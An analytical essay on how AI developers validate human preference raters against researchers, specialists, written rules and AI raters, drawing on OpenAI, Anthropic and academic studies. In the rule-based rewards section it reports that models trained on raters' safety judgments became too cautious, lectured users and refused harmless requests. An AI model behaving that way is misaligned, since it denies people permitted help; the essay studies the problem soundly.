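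Strangers who knew more about the subject did not agree with the searcher significantly more often. On a seven-point scale, the median searcher rated their own knowledge at 6 and the median stranger at 1. Several earlier studies that Wakeling and colleagues review found that knowledge helped, although another found that people without legal training judged documents for legal searches better than experts did.

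The most useful result for developers is that majority voting did not improve agreement with the searcher. A majority of the five strangers matched the searcher on 79% of documents, no more than a single stranger did. If the five had made independent mistakes, their majority would have matched the searcher on about 93%, or a little under 90% after allowing for the searcher's own slips.

All five strangers had read the same description, which left out things the searcher knew. Some searchers had already looked into their topic, so a page that told them nothing new was worth less to them. Others could not decide which standard to use, and one wondered whether to judge as "being me and knowing what I was looking for" or as a participant going by the description. The searcher may also have been wrong on some of these documents. A majority vote cannot supply information that the instructions omitted,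 though majority votes helped in OpenAI's 2020 project, where more of the disagreement probably came from individual mistakes.

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, scored Microsoft's own staff against the searchers whose intent they were judging, which no preference project described so far has done. The study used about 2.5 million pairs of results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which the searcher had marked one result as better than the other. The searchers were employees and contractors doing their ordinary searches, and members of the public. A judge was right about a pair if the judge's labels put the searcher's preferred result ahead.

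The baseline was Bing's general pool of crowd workers, who had minimal training. The best crowd workers, whom Bing had recruited for this kind of task and supervised closely, were 19% more accurate than that pool. Full-time employees, mostly scientists and engineers working on search quality, were 24% more accurate, and GPT-4 was 28% more accurate. Good recruitment and supervision therefore closed most of the accuracy gap between the general pool and the staff, which supports the 2020 approach to raters.

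However, GPT-4 matched searchers' preferences more often than the staff did. When GPT-4 and an employee preferred different results, only one of them could have matched the searcher, so GPT-4 must have been right in more of those cases. If Bing had used employees' choices as the reference, as OpenAI and Anthropic used researchers' choices, it would have counted every such disagreement as an error by GPT-4.

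The comparison is not entirely even. Bing chose GPT-4's prompt by how well it matched searchers, while people worked from guidelines and training. Thomas and colleagues warn that the results depend on Bing's own contracts and training, and they give only relative accuracy, so we don't know how often anyone was right. Some of the searchers were Microsoft employees, and staff sometimes reviewed labels before they entered the reference set. Both would probably raise the employees' scores.

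### An expert against a crowd

When a task doesn't depend on one person's own needs, researchers often compare a crowd's judgments with a specialist's. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, asked German speakers whether comments on political parties' TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants. Hostility to immigrants is hard to separate from criticism of immigration policy, and when a pilot used a single question, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.175. The researchers then asked raters first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49.

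An independent expert who had not seen the crowd's answers labelled 120 of the comments using the same two questions. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. At least ten of the 14 disagreements must have been on comments that had divided the crowd. Unanimity among raters is easy to measure, and it identified comments on which an expert was likely to agree with the crowd.

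The expert agreed with individual raters more (0.65) than the raters agreed with each other (0.47), though the second figure covers all 1,200 comments in the test set. Hakimi and colleagues take this as justification for combining raters' answers into a majority label. The two-option model also predicts this result for a judge who makes very few errors. Someone who always gave the answer the crowd leans towards would score about 0.69 against single raters, the square root of 0.47, and the expert came close to that. This is good evidence that the crowd's label is more than noise. However, the expert was given the same two questions as the raters, and those questions contain a definition of hostility, so the 88.3% is not evidence that the definition is right.

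He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, used a researcher's labels more cautiously than the laboratories with entry tests did. They had 415 workers sort pieces of scientific abstracts into categories such as method and finding. After each batch of 50 abstracts, one of the researchers labelled ten and calculated each worker's accuracy on them, how often the worker agreed with the majority, and how often the worker used a rare category. The team then read the labels of the most suspicious workers and removed only those who were consistently wrong or seemed to be spamming, so a worker who was right when the researcher was wrong had some chance of staying. The best combination of workers' labels was 81.5% accurate, but we can't say how much the filtering contributed because the team did not run a version without it.

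### Whether the reference holds still

The person whose labels serve as the reference also makes mistakes. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to give reasons for their relevance judgments, then used those reasons to see who was at fault when workers disagreed with TREC's original assessors. Many of the workers' judgments were plausible, and in many cases the TREC assessor had made the error.

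Ziegler and colleagues admitted in 2019 that consistent labelling was difficult for honest labellers, including themselves. Evidence from search suggests that this is common. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which assessors who saw a document a second time gave it the same label only 52% of the time. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowd workers' labels vary with the time of day, the day of the week, fatigue, anchoring on earlier items and switching between tasks. Researchers who judge comparisons in the gaps between their meetings are presumably affected in the same ways.

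Measuring how often researchers repeat their own choices would show whether they disagree with each other because their judgments are inconsistent or because their standards differ. Suppose OpenAI's 2020 researchers, who agreed with each other 73% of the time, had each judged the same pairs again a few weeks later without seeing their first answers. If they had also matched their own earlier choices about 73% of the time, there would be no sign of different standards, and collecting more labels per comparison would bring the reference closer to the team's considered judgment. If they had matched their own choices 95% of the time, most of the disagreement would come from steady differences in their views, and extra labels from one researcher would only measure that researcher's taste more precisely. OpenAI and Anthropic did not include this rate among the agreement rates they published for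 their preference projects.

Some data exist on raters' repeated judgments. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers work hard on combining people's preferences without first asking whether the answers are preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that the same person may answer quite differently a few months later. To look for this in AI training data, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases where one person had scored two nearly identical items. PRISM contains scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a prompt is. The researchers counted scores at least 15 points apart as inconsistent.

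By that standard, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and the reply were identical both times, and the two scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to a chatbot that answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 cases by likely cause and judged 25 to be "non-attitudes", where the content gave no real basis for a preference. Another 14 were preferences that the person seemed to have formed on the spot. One rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because all 44 cases were inconsistent answers, they don't show that over half of all answers are non-attitudes.

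The individual cases are good evidence that large reversals happen, but I would not rely on the exact headline rates. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations come from pairs of prompts that differ in meaning, where a gap between the scores may be correct. Among the 281 observations from prompts with the same meaning, 29% of the scores were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Some of the published numbers also conflict. PluriHarms reports 240 inconsistent pairs, but its detailed breakdown implies about 370 with gaps large enough to count. In PRISM, the average gap across all pairs is 23.7 points, although four in five pairs are reportedly less than 15 points apart. The remaining fifth would then have to differ by nearly 60 points on average.

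The participants were also ordinary people giving scores, while the laboratories mostly asked raters to choose between outputs. A reply whose score drifts from 80 to 60 may still beat one that stays at 40. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and are mainly concerned about value-laden questions such as harm and political neutrality. Nobody has run the same analysis on the researchers who supply reference labels.

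In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, PluriHarms raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A developer who kept only the more consistent raters would therefore get a stricter dataset, but Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

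Consistency tests also can't detect differences in how people interpret the task. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may still repeat their own answers every time. A researcher who consistently applied an idiosyncratic reading of the guidelines would look like an excellent reference on these tests.

### Criteria that change during grading

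A task-setter's standard can also change for good reasons. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners who build products on language models grade a model's outputs. Most worked on a task the researchers supplied, in which a model had to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The practitioners marked outputs good or bad and wrote criteria. A tool called EvalGen turned the criteria into automatic checks and kept those that best matched the grades.

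Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun, then decided after seeing more outputs that it was enough if most were. Several participants went back to change earlier grades. One who could not decide how to treat hashtags said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

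Another participant twice marked an output as bad, though they didn't think it was, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A rater who does this will look stable in a test of repeated judgments, which is a reason to leave weeks between the two rounds and hide the first answers.

The study was small, and participants spent at most 40 minutes grading and exploring the tool. Criteria might settle after a few hours, especially for people working on their own product, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it. Participants adjusted their criteria to the outputs they happened to see, so a new model with new kinds of mistakes could lead them to change their criteria again. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme after reading more students' work.

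Labels from the first week of a project may therefore record a standard that the researchers no longer hold. An entry test built from those labels would reject candidates who apply the current standard, and a rater who learned from them would later seem to be getting worse. OpenAI's 2020 team lowered this risk by judging many comparisons themselves before they wrote instructions for the larger group. Researchers can check for the problem with little effort by relabeling some of their early comparisons blind before using them to test anyone. If many labels change, the early ones should not serve as a reference.

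### What agreement after discussion means

Discussion raised agreement among OpenAI's 2020 researchers from 73% to about 95%, either because it corrected mistakes or because some of them gave way. In the two-option model, 73% agreement implies that each researcher gives the considered judgment 84% of the time. Two researchers will then both be right on about 71% of comparisons, both be wrong on 3% and disagree on the remaining 27%. If discussion settles every disagreement and the person who was right always prevails, the agreed answers are right 97% of the time. If the outcome is instead unrelated to who was right, half the disagreements are settled wrongly and the agreed answers are right 84% of the time, the same as one researcher working alone. Labels made after discussion could therefore be a much better reference than ordinary ones, or no better.

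Researchers who had not heard the discussion could separate the two explanations by judging the split comparisons alone. They should agree with the settled answer about 84% of the time if discussion corrects mistakes, and about 50% of the time if one side merely persuades the other. Forty split comparisons, out of about 150 in total, would be enough to tell these extremes apart. Detecting a mixture of correction and persuasion would take more.

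A result near 50% would still have two explanations, because the summaries in a split pair may be so close that there is no right answer. Asking the original researchers again, privately and some weeks later, would help. People who gave way to a colleague should tend to return to their first choice, while those who had noticed a missing fact should stay with their second. The researchers could also reconsider some of the split comparisons alone, for as long as a discussion takes. If that settled as many of them in the same direction, the improvement would have come from the extra time, and a developer could get it without the risk of researchers influencing one another.

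## Surveys of whether researchers' preferences match those of users and the public

A researcher can judge carefully and consistently and still want something from a model that most of its users do not. Several surveys since 2022 have collected other people's preferences to check for this difference, but in the main ones, researchers and members of the public did not judge the same model outputs.

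### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked whose preferences their model, InstructGPT, reflected. Its behaviour depended on the raters who compared outputs and on the OpenAI researchers who wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. Customers also influenced it because they wrote most of the prompts used for comparisons. A customer may want something its own users do not, such as a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, so people in the company's own networks were overrepresented.

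Ouyang and colleagues claim only that their method can align a model to a particular group of people for a particular use, not that the researchers, raters or customers are "the right source of preferences". They think no single model could match everyone's preferences, and they suggest building models that different groups could adapt to their own values. On this account, researcher–rater agreement measures how closely one chosen group's preferences match another's, and the choice of group must be justified separately.

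OpenAI tested whether its results depended on the particular raters it had hired. It split them into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four and had the models predict the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices they had trained on. The small drop suggests that the hired raters had similar preferences. But OpenAI had hired them partly for agreeing with its researchers, so the test did not measure how well the models would predict the choices of people it had rejected. The unscreened raters' preference for InstructGPT is also weak evidence of shared preferences, because they were comparing it with the older GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and people with very different values could agree on that.

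The 2020 and 2022 papers both include a voluntary, anonymous survey of raters. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues received 21 replies. Of the respondents, 45% were American, 30% Filipino and 62% women. In 2022, 19 of about 40 raters replied. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each and Americans 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. With so few replies, each person accounts for about five percentage points. Neither paper gives the same details about the researchers, so readers cannot compare the two groups even by age or nationality. Neither survey asked raters about their politics or values.

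### AI practitioners, crowdworkers and the US public

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who build AI systems and people who don't about their values. They recruited 743 people to match the US census on gender, age, race, region and income, and 755 US crowdworkers from an online platform, many of whom had probably labelled AI training data. They also recruited 175 people who described themselves as AI practitioners, 156 through an open call on Twitter and 19 through mailing lists inside a large technology company. After they excluded everyone who failed more than one attention check, 516 members of the public, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners remained.

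Each person picked the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12 that included safety, privacy and fairness. They then rated how much particular values mattered in four imagined systems, which predicted disease for a clinic, screened loan applicants, matched adverts to viewers and recommended films. Finally, they said which of two conflicting values a product team should put first.

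Safety was among the top five values for 76% of the public, and more than 60% also chose performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers answered much like the public, though fewer of them chose accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

Practitioners also rated six of the seven values as less important than the public did, by 0.05 to 0.10 after adjusting for people's backgrounds and the type of system. A typical rating was about 0.8. The type of system could make a larger difference, as people rated accountability and fairness 0.18 lower for the film recommender than for the loan screener.

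The questions about conflicting values are the closest to what raters do, because a rater often has to choose between replies that are better in different ways. The public, crowdworkers and practitioners mostly agreed on these questions. All three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and privacy ahead of performance. They differed on fairness against performance, where the public split almost evenly and practitioners leaned towards fairness. After Jakesch and colleagues controlled for background, including political views, the practitioners' difference from the public was no longer statistically significant, but the crowdworkers' was. The paper's text describes crowdworkers as less likely than the public to put performance first, but its results table shows them as more likely.

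Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political differences explain about 27% of the gap between practitioners and the public over fairness. About 52% of practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public. The smaller share of women and Black people among practitioners explains about 15% of their lower importance ratings. A more representative team would probably narrow these gaps without closing them. Background, group and type of system together explained at most 15% of the variation in how important people rated a value, and at most 8% of the variation in their answers about conflicts between values. So if OpenAI had published its researchers' demographics, readers would have learned little about how those researchers judge a summary or a reply.

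This survey is good evidence that people who work on AI can rank values differently from the public, but weaker evidence about the researchers whose labels serve as a reference. Few of the practitioners surveyed are likely to have written instructions for raters, and the questions were about predictive systems, not chatbots. Two people who both put safety first may still disagree about whether a particular reply is safe. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) adds that the survey recorded people's answers but not their reasoning.

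The most awkward result for developers is that crowdworkers' answers were closer to the public's than practitioners' answers were. If the same is true of preferences between replies, choosing crowdworkers who agree with practitioners would make the group less like the public. But the crowdworkers in the survey all lived in the United States, unlike most of InstructGPT's raters.

### Public rankings and OpenAI's Model Spec

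By 2025 OpenAI could compare public preferences with its Model Spec instead of with its researchers' choices. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. OpenAI chose prompts that people might reasonably disagree about how to answer. Each participant ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. Three of the replies were written to reflect different opinions, and one came from GPT-4o.

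OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to GPT-5 Thinking and had it rank the same replies by what the document required. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is not comparable to the 73–77% agreement between raters and researchers in 2020. OpenAI does not give a chance level or the rate at which participants agreed with each other. If it counted pairs of replies, chance would be 50% and the chance-corrected agreement would be 0.6. OpenAI also compared participants with a model's reading of the Spec. It acknowledges that the model had trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected that reading. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's training rather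 than from the Spec.

OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Its reviewers considered risks that a person ranking a single reply would have no reason to think about, such as the risk that a permissive rule could allow mass manipulation. This is a fair reason not to turn rankings straight into rules. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

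The survey did not measure how often OpenAI's own researchers would have ranked the replies as the public did, which is the comparison that matters most for the agreement check. People who knew the intended reading of the Spec took part in the internal review. OpenAI notes that they could not have ranked hundreds of thousands of replies, but they could have ranked a few hundred. Since OpenAI has released the participants' data, it would need only the researchers' rankings to make the comparison.

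### A constitution drawn up from public votes

Anthropic trained a model on rules proposed by members of the public, using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges outputs against a written list of principles called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1,000 US adults proposed rules for an AI system and voted on one another's proposals. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers then selected proposals by their votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, trained a model on the result and evaluated it.

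About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. Huang and colleagues compared models trained on the two constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions, and the two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

This suggests that a developer can let the public help write a model's constitution without making the model less capable. Or it may mean that the standard tests barely measure the values on which the constitutions differed. It is also unclear which principles caused the difference. According to *C3AI*, as of 2025 nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

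*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes the public model's results as a sign that alignment could become more democratic, but cautions that the process is a form of majority rule, in which proposals that divide people tend to drop out. The researchers also decided how to group and word the remaining proposals. Like OpenAI, Anthropic compared the public's wishes with a document, so the experiment does not show how its researchers and the public would have judged the same replies.

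### What screening removes

Raters can disagree with researchers because they have different values or because they believe different things about the world. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and US adults what they expected from AI. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff, and 5% of US workers, expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

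The study shows that a laboratory's staff and the public can hold very different beliefs about AI, but it did not ask anyone to compare replies. Such beliefs could affect a comparison. If a user asks whether to train as an accountant, a researcher who expects AI to do most office work within four years may think a reassuring answer is misleading, while a rater may think it is sensible.

Some object to screening raters by agreement because the agreement rate counts a rater's considered disagreement with researchers as an error, just as it would a careless click. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe OpenAI's hiring of raters for agreement with its researchers as a selection effect in the preference data. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback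 Learning in Large Language Models for Subjective Human Preferences and Values*, raise the wider question of whose feedback developers collect on subjective matters. *From Values to Frameworks* repeats the warning that practitioners whose values differ from the public's are a risk to responsible development.

Suppose a fifth of the comparisons in an entry test depend on values, such as how bluntly a model should criticise pseudoscience. A careful candidate who takes the opposite view from the researchers might match them on 10% of those comparisons and 90% of the rest, or 74% overall. A careless candidate who shares the researchers' values might also match them on 74% of all comparisons. On a 30-question test with a pass mark of 23, both would pass a little under half the time, while a careful candidate who shared the researchers' values would almost always pass. If 30% of careful applicants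 held the opposing view, they would make up only about one in six of the careful people hired.

Other measurements could distinguish careful dissenters from careless candidates. Two careful dissenters would agree with each other on about 82% of comparisons, because they lean the same way on the disputed ones. Two careless candidates would agree on only about 62% if they made their mistakes independently. A dissenter's disagreements would also fall mostly on one subject, and would probably recur if the developer asked again. He and colleagues did something similar when they read the labels of suspicious workers before removing anyone. OpenAI did not report how the candidates it rejected for InstructGPT had answered, so outsiders cannot tell how many were careless.

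The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. People who disagree about politics can still agree on whether a summary leaves out the main point. In the 2025 survey, respondents agreed least with the Spec on politics, sexual content and conspiracy theories, so an entry test with many questions on these topics would reject more people for their views. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering harm ratings for consistency can also shift a dataset's values.

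### The case for a target set by the developer

Developers, unlike raters, are accountable for what their models do. One goal of the Model Spec is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A company that may be liable for its model's medical advice has good reason to decide for itself how cautious that advice should be, and to avoid hiring raters who won't apply its decision, even if their disagreement is sincere.

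Dropping the screening test would not make raters representative of the public. Most of the InstructGPT raters who answered the survey were young graduates, and nearly two thirds came from three countries. In Anthropic's 2022 project, which did not screen for agreement, a few crowdworkers had at one point produced most of the data. A model trained on unscreened choices learns the views of the raters who do the most work, and those raters were not chosen to represent anyone else.

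Training also needs a consistent target, because a reward model gives each output a single score. If half the raters want the model to refuse a certain request and half want it to comply, the two replies will get similar scores, and chance variation in the data may determine which one the model learns to give. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that the average preference is always the right one to follow when raters disagree. For text that mainly affects a minority group, they suggest giving more weight to raters from that group. The developer has to make that decision deliberately, because raters who each follow their own view cannot make it.

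A written target also lets outsiders challenge the developer's choices, as Röttger and colleagues noted. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the document as open to such challenge and as a common framework for training, evaluation and governance. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* similarly argues that the public can read and debate a constitution's principles more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. A developer can then ask a larger and more varied sample than any team of raters about the principles, and ask for their reasons, which raters don't give when they click on the better reply. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people and an ambition to seek much broader input.

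This is a strong reply, and the surveys support part of it. The OpenAI and Anthropic projects show that a developer can consult about 1,000 people and use the answers to change a written target. Jakesch and colleagues' survey gives a reason to do so, because practitioners left to themselves might set different priorities. Surveys can also measure whether people accept a company having the final say because it is responsible for the product, though they can't settle whether it should. In the United States, most people apparently don't accept this. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

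Consulting the public about the target document also affects which raters are hired only if the researchers' labels follow that document. An entry test scores candidates against labels that particular researchers chose, and those researchers may interpret a principle such as "be objective" in light of their own politics. The public could then change the document's wording without changing who gets hired. A developer that relies on public consultation would need to relabel its entry test whenever the document changes and check the new labels against the judgments of the people it consulted.

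## When specialists, written rules or AI models take a role in the check

A researcher can read a Reddit post and judge a summary of it. When the task is to judge whether an answer about chest pain is safe, the rater may be a doctor and the researcher may not, so a disagreement between them is more likely to be the researcher's mistake. For such work, some developers now compare raters' choices with those of specialists instead of their own researchers. Others score raters against a written rule, have a language model do the rating, or use a language model to check human raters.

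### Specialists as the reference

In 2025, OpenAI published two large tests in which specialists set the standard and a language model can do the marking. For *HealthBench*, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) recruited 262 physicians, who wrote criteria for good replies in 5,000 conversations about health. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets. OpenAI compared its decisions with those of physicians on 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were important. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. It did better than the average physician on five of the test's seven themes.

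*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers work from 44 occupations. Specialists from each occupation compared an AI model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Specialists agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an AI rater agreed with them 66% of the time. In the two-option model, those rates imply an accuracy of about 82% for a specialist and about 75% for the AI rater. These estimates are rough because specialists could also call a tie.

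When specialists serve as the reference, OpenAI no longer has to assume that its researchers know medicine or accounting, but it still has to assume that the specialists judge by the standard it wants the model to meet. For example, a physician knows better than a researcher whether a dose is safe, but may not know better how long a reply a frightened user will read.

A single specialist is also a weak reference if colleagues would have answered differently. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students classify sentences from TED talks by whether they expressed a feeling, judged someone's behaviour or evaluated a thing. Two students labelled each talk, and their agreement was poor despite a semester of training. One senior researcher then labelled 440 sentences, which became the gold standard. Language models did best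 when scored against that researcher's labels, reaching an F1 of 0.77 after further training. But no second specialist labelled the 440 sentences, and linguists often confuse two of the three categories, so the models may have learned one person's reading of the theory rather than the theory itself.

### How often specialists agree with other specialists

Specialists' disagreement is clearer in AI safety research, where Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured it at several stages for their benchmark *TASTE*. They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to judge 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers independently scored each group of three proposals, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for scoring and four for discussion.

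Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion. A test much like this would show whether OpenAI's 2020 discussions corrected mistakes or merely produced consensus. The table gives agreement with the other pair, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
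|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Taken together, the researchers did no better than chance before or after discussion. Agreement rose only on comparisons where the researcher felt strongly confident, by nine points with an error of about eight. That group also contains different comparisons before and after discussion, because researchers could change their stated confidence.

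Baig and colleagues report an improvement from 53% to 68%, but it combines the effect of discussion with that of discarding more than four fifths of the comparisons. The discussions may have helped researchers recognise which of their judgments were sound, but on average did not bring a pair's preferences closer to those of colleagues who had not taken part. Agreement within a discussion can therefore be poor evidence of agreement with anyone else. Because proposals are much harder to judge than summaries, the result does not show that OpenAI's researchers gained nothing from talking.

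Judging by the transcripts, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time or information should fix those. But 23% came from different expectations about how a technique would perform, and another 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Equally careful specialists could hold either position, so a majority vote would depend on whom the developer had recruited.

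To get a usable reference, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The estimate comes from 85 pairs and often combines the scores of two different people, one for each proposal, which they think makes it slightly too low. A developer could use these labels to test raters, but only on the kind of pair where a researcher was confident.

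### Turning instructions into statements a model can check

Written rules can avoid dependence on any one person's choice. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used them for requests involving erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. OpenAI wanted to replace much of the raters' work because detailed instructions were hard to write and quickly went out of date. Where the instructions left gaps, raters fell back on their own biases, and the resulting models became too cautious or lectured the user. When OpenAI changed its policy, it had to pay for new labels.

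Researchers wrote something close to a scoring formula for raters. In a simplified example, a reply that refuses a forbidden request scores 7 if it contains a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. It loses a point for each fault, such as judgmental language, and scores 1 if it contains the forbidden material. Mu and colleagues found that language models were less accurate when asked to apply a whole policy than when asked one narrow question. They therefore broke the policy into true-or-false statements called propositions, such as "the reply contains a short apology" and "the reply contains judgmental language".

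Rules then rank combinations of propositions according to the type of request. If the model should refuse outright, a plain refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above a reply that complies. An AI rater reads each reply and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. During training, OpenAI adds these estimates to the ordinary reward model's score:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

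Each φ is one of the AI rater's probabilities or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. There are 18 to 23 of these terms, depending on the type of request. To set the weights, OpenAI had a model write replies of known quality for each prompt. For a request the model should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one reply containing the forbidden material. The policy determines how these replies rank, so no rater has to compare them.

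Researchers still supplied labels by hand, but these recorded whether each proposition was true of 518 replies. They adjusted the AI rater's instructions to make its answers match theirs as closely as possible. The largest model matched them 94% of the time, and smaller ones 75%, 68% and 44%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Mu and colleagues call this accuracy, but it is the rate of agreement between researchers and a rater, here a model.

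The 94% is probably a little high, because Mu and colleagues tuned the instructions on the same 518 replies. If a ranking depended on four propositions and the AI rater's mistakes were independent, the rater would get all four right only about 77% of the time. Even so, the researchers' labels are more credible here than their preferences between summaries, since two people rarely disagree about whether a reply contains an apology.

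On an F1 measure that combines safety with usefulness, the model trained with rules scored 97.1, a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, and a model trained on raters' safety judgments scored 91.7. Much of the rules' advantage came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Mu and colleagues scored all three models by the behaviour their policy called for, so the result shows that rules conveyed the policy better than raters did, but not that the policy was right. They assume that the relevant people had already settled the policy, and they leave the question of how to design one to others.

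### Broader documents and the judgment they need

People can apply the same written rules differently. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, prepared detailed guidelines for seven labelling tasks and had ten professional annotators try them on about 50 items per task. They answered the annotators' questions and revised the guidelines. Five annotators then independently labelled each of 1,500 items per task. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.84, for sorting billing records into 31 categories, to 0.39, for a yes-or-no task on medical privacy.

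Ke and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to difficult items rather than inconsistent readings of the rules, but we can't tell those causes apart from the labels alone. When they train a system to label the items, they count an answer as correct if at least two of the five people gave it. On a yes-or-no task, this makes both answers correct whenever people split three to two. This is fair when a guideline allows two readings, but a developer who wants one particular reading can't learn from it whether raters applied that reading.

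OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are much broader than the safety policy Mu and colleagues used. The Model Spec sorts instructions by authority, from rules nobody can override to defaults that a user can change, and illustrates many of them with good and bad replies. Those examples could serve directly as test items for raters. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, contains a few absolute prohibitions, but most of the text explains the company's reasons and leaves the model to weigh them. Anthropic has said that its model Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies.

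A document that explains its reasons covers more situations than a list of propositions, but it is harder to check ratings against. For example, two careful readers may disagree about whether a reply shows enough concern for a user's independence. Both companies also instruct their models to look past the literal wording to the purpose behind it. Anyone who scores raters against either document therefore has to know that purpose, and the researchers are most likely to know it.

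### A rule followed and an intent missed

In one OpenAI experiment, some raters who ranked replies to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. A developer could write this preference down as a rule: "A reply to a user who mentions suicide must express sympathy and give the number of a crisis line."

A user in Warsaw writes in English that they no longer want to live. Two replies are equally sympathetic. One gives the US crisis line number, and the other asks where the user is and urges them to call the local emergency services or go to someone nearby. Only the first reply satisfies the written rule, so a rater, a researcher and an AI rater who all apply the rule will agree perfectly in choosing it. But the developer wanted the user to reach help, and the first reply makes that less likely.

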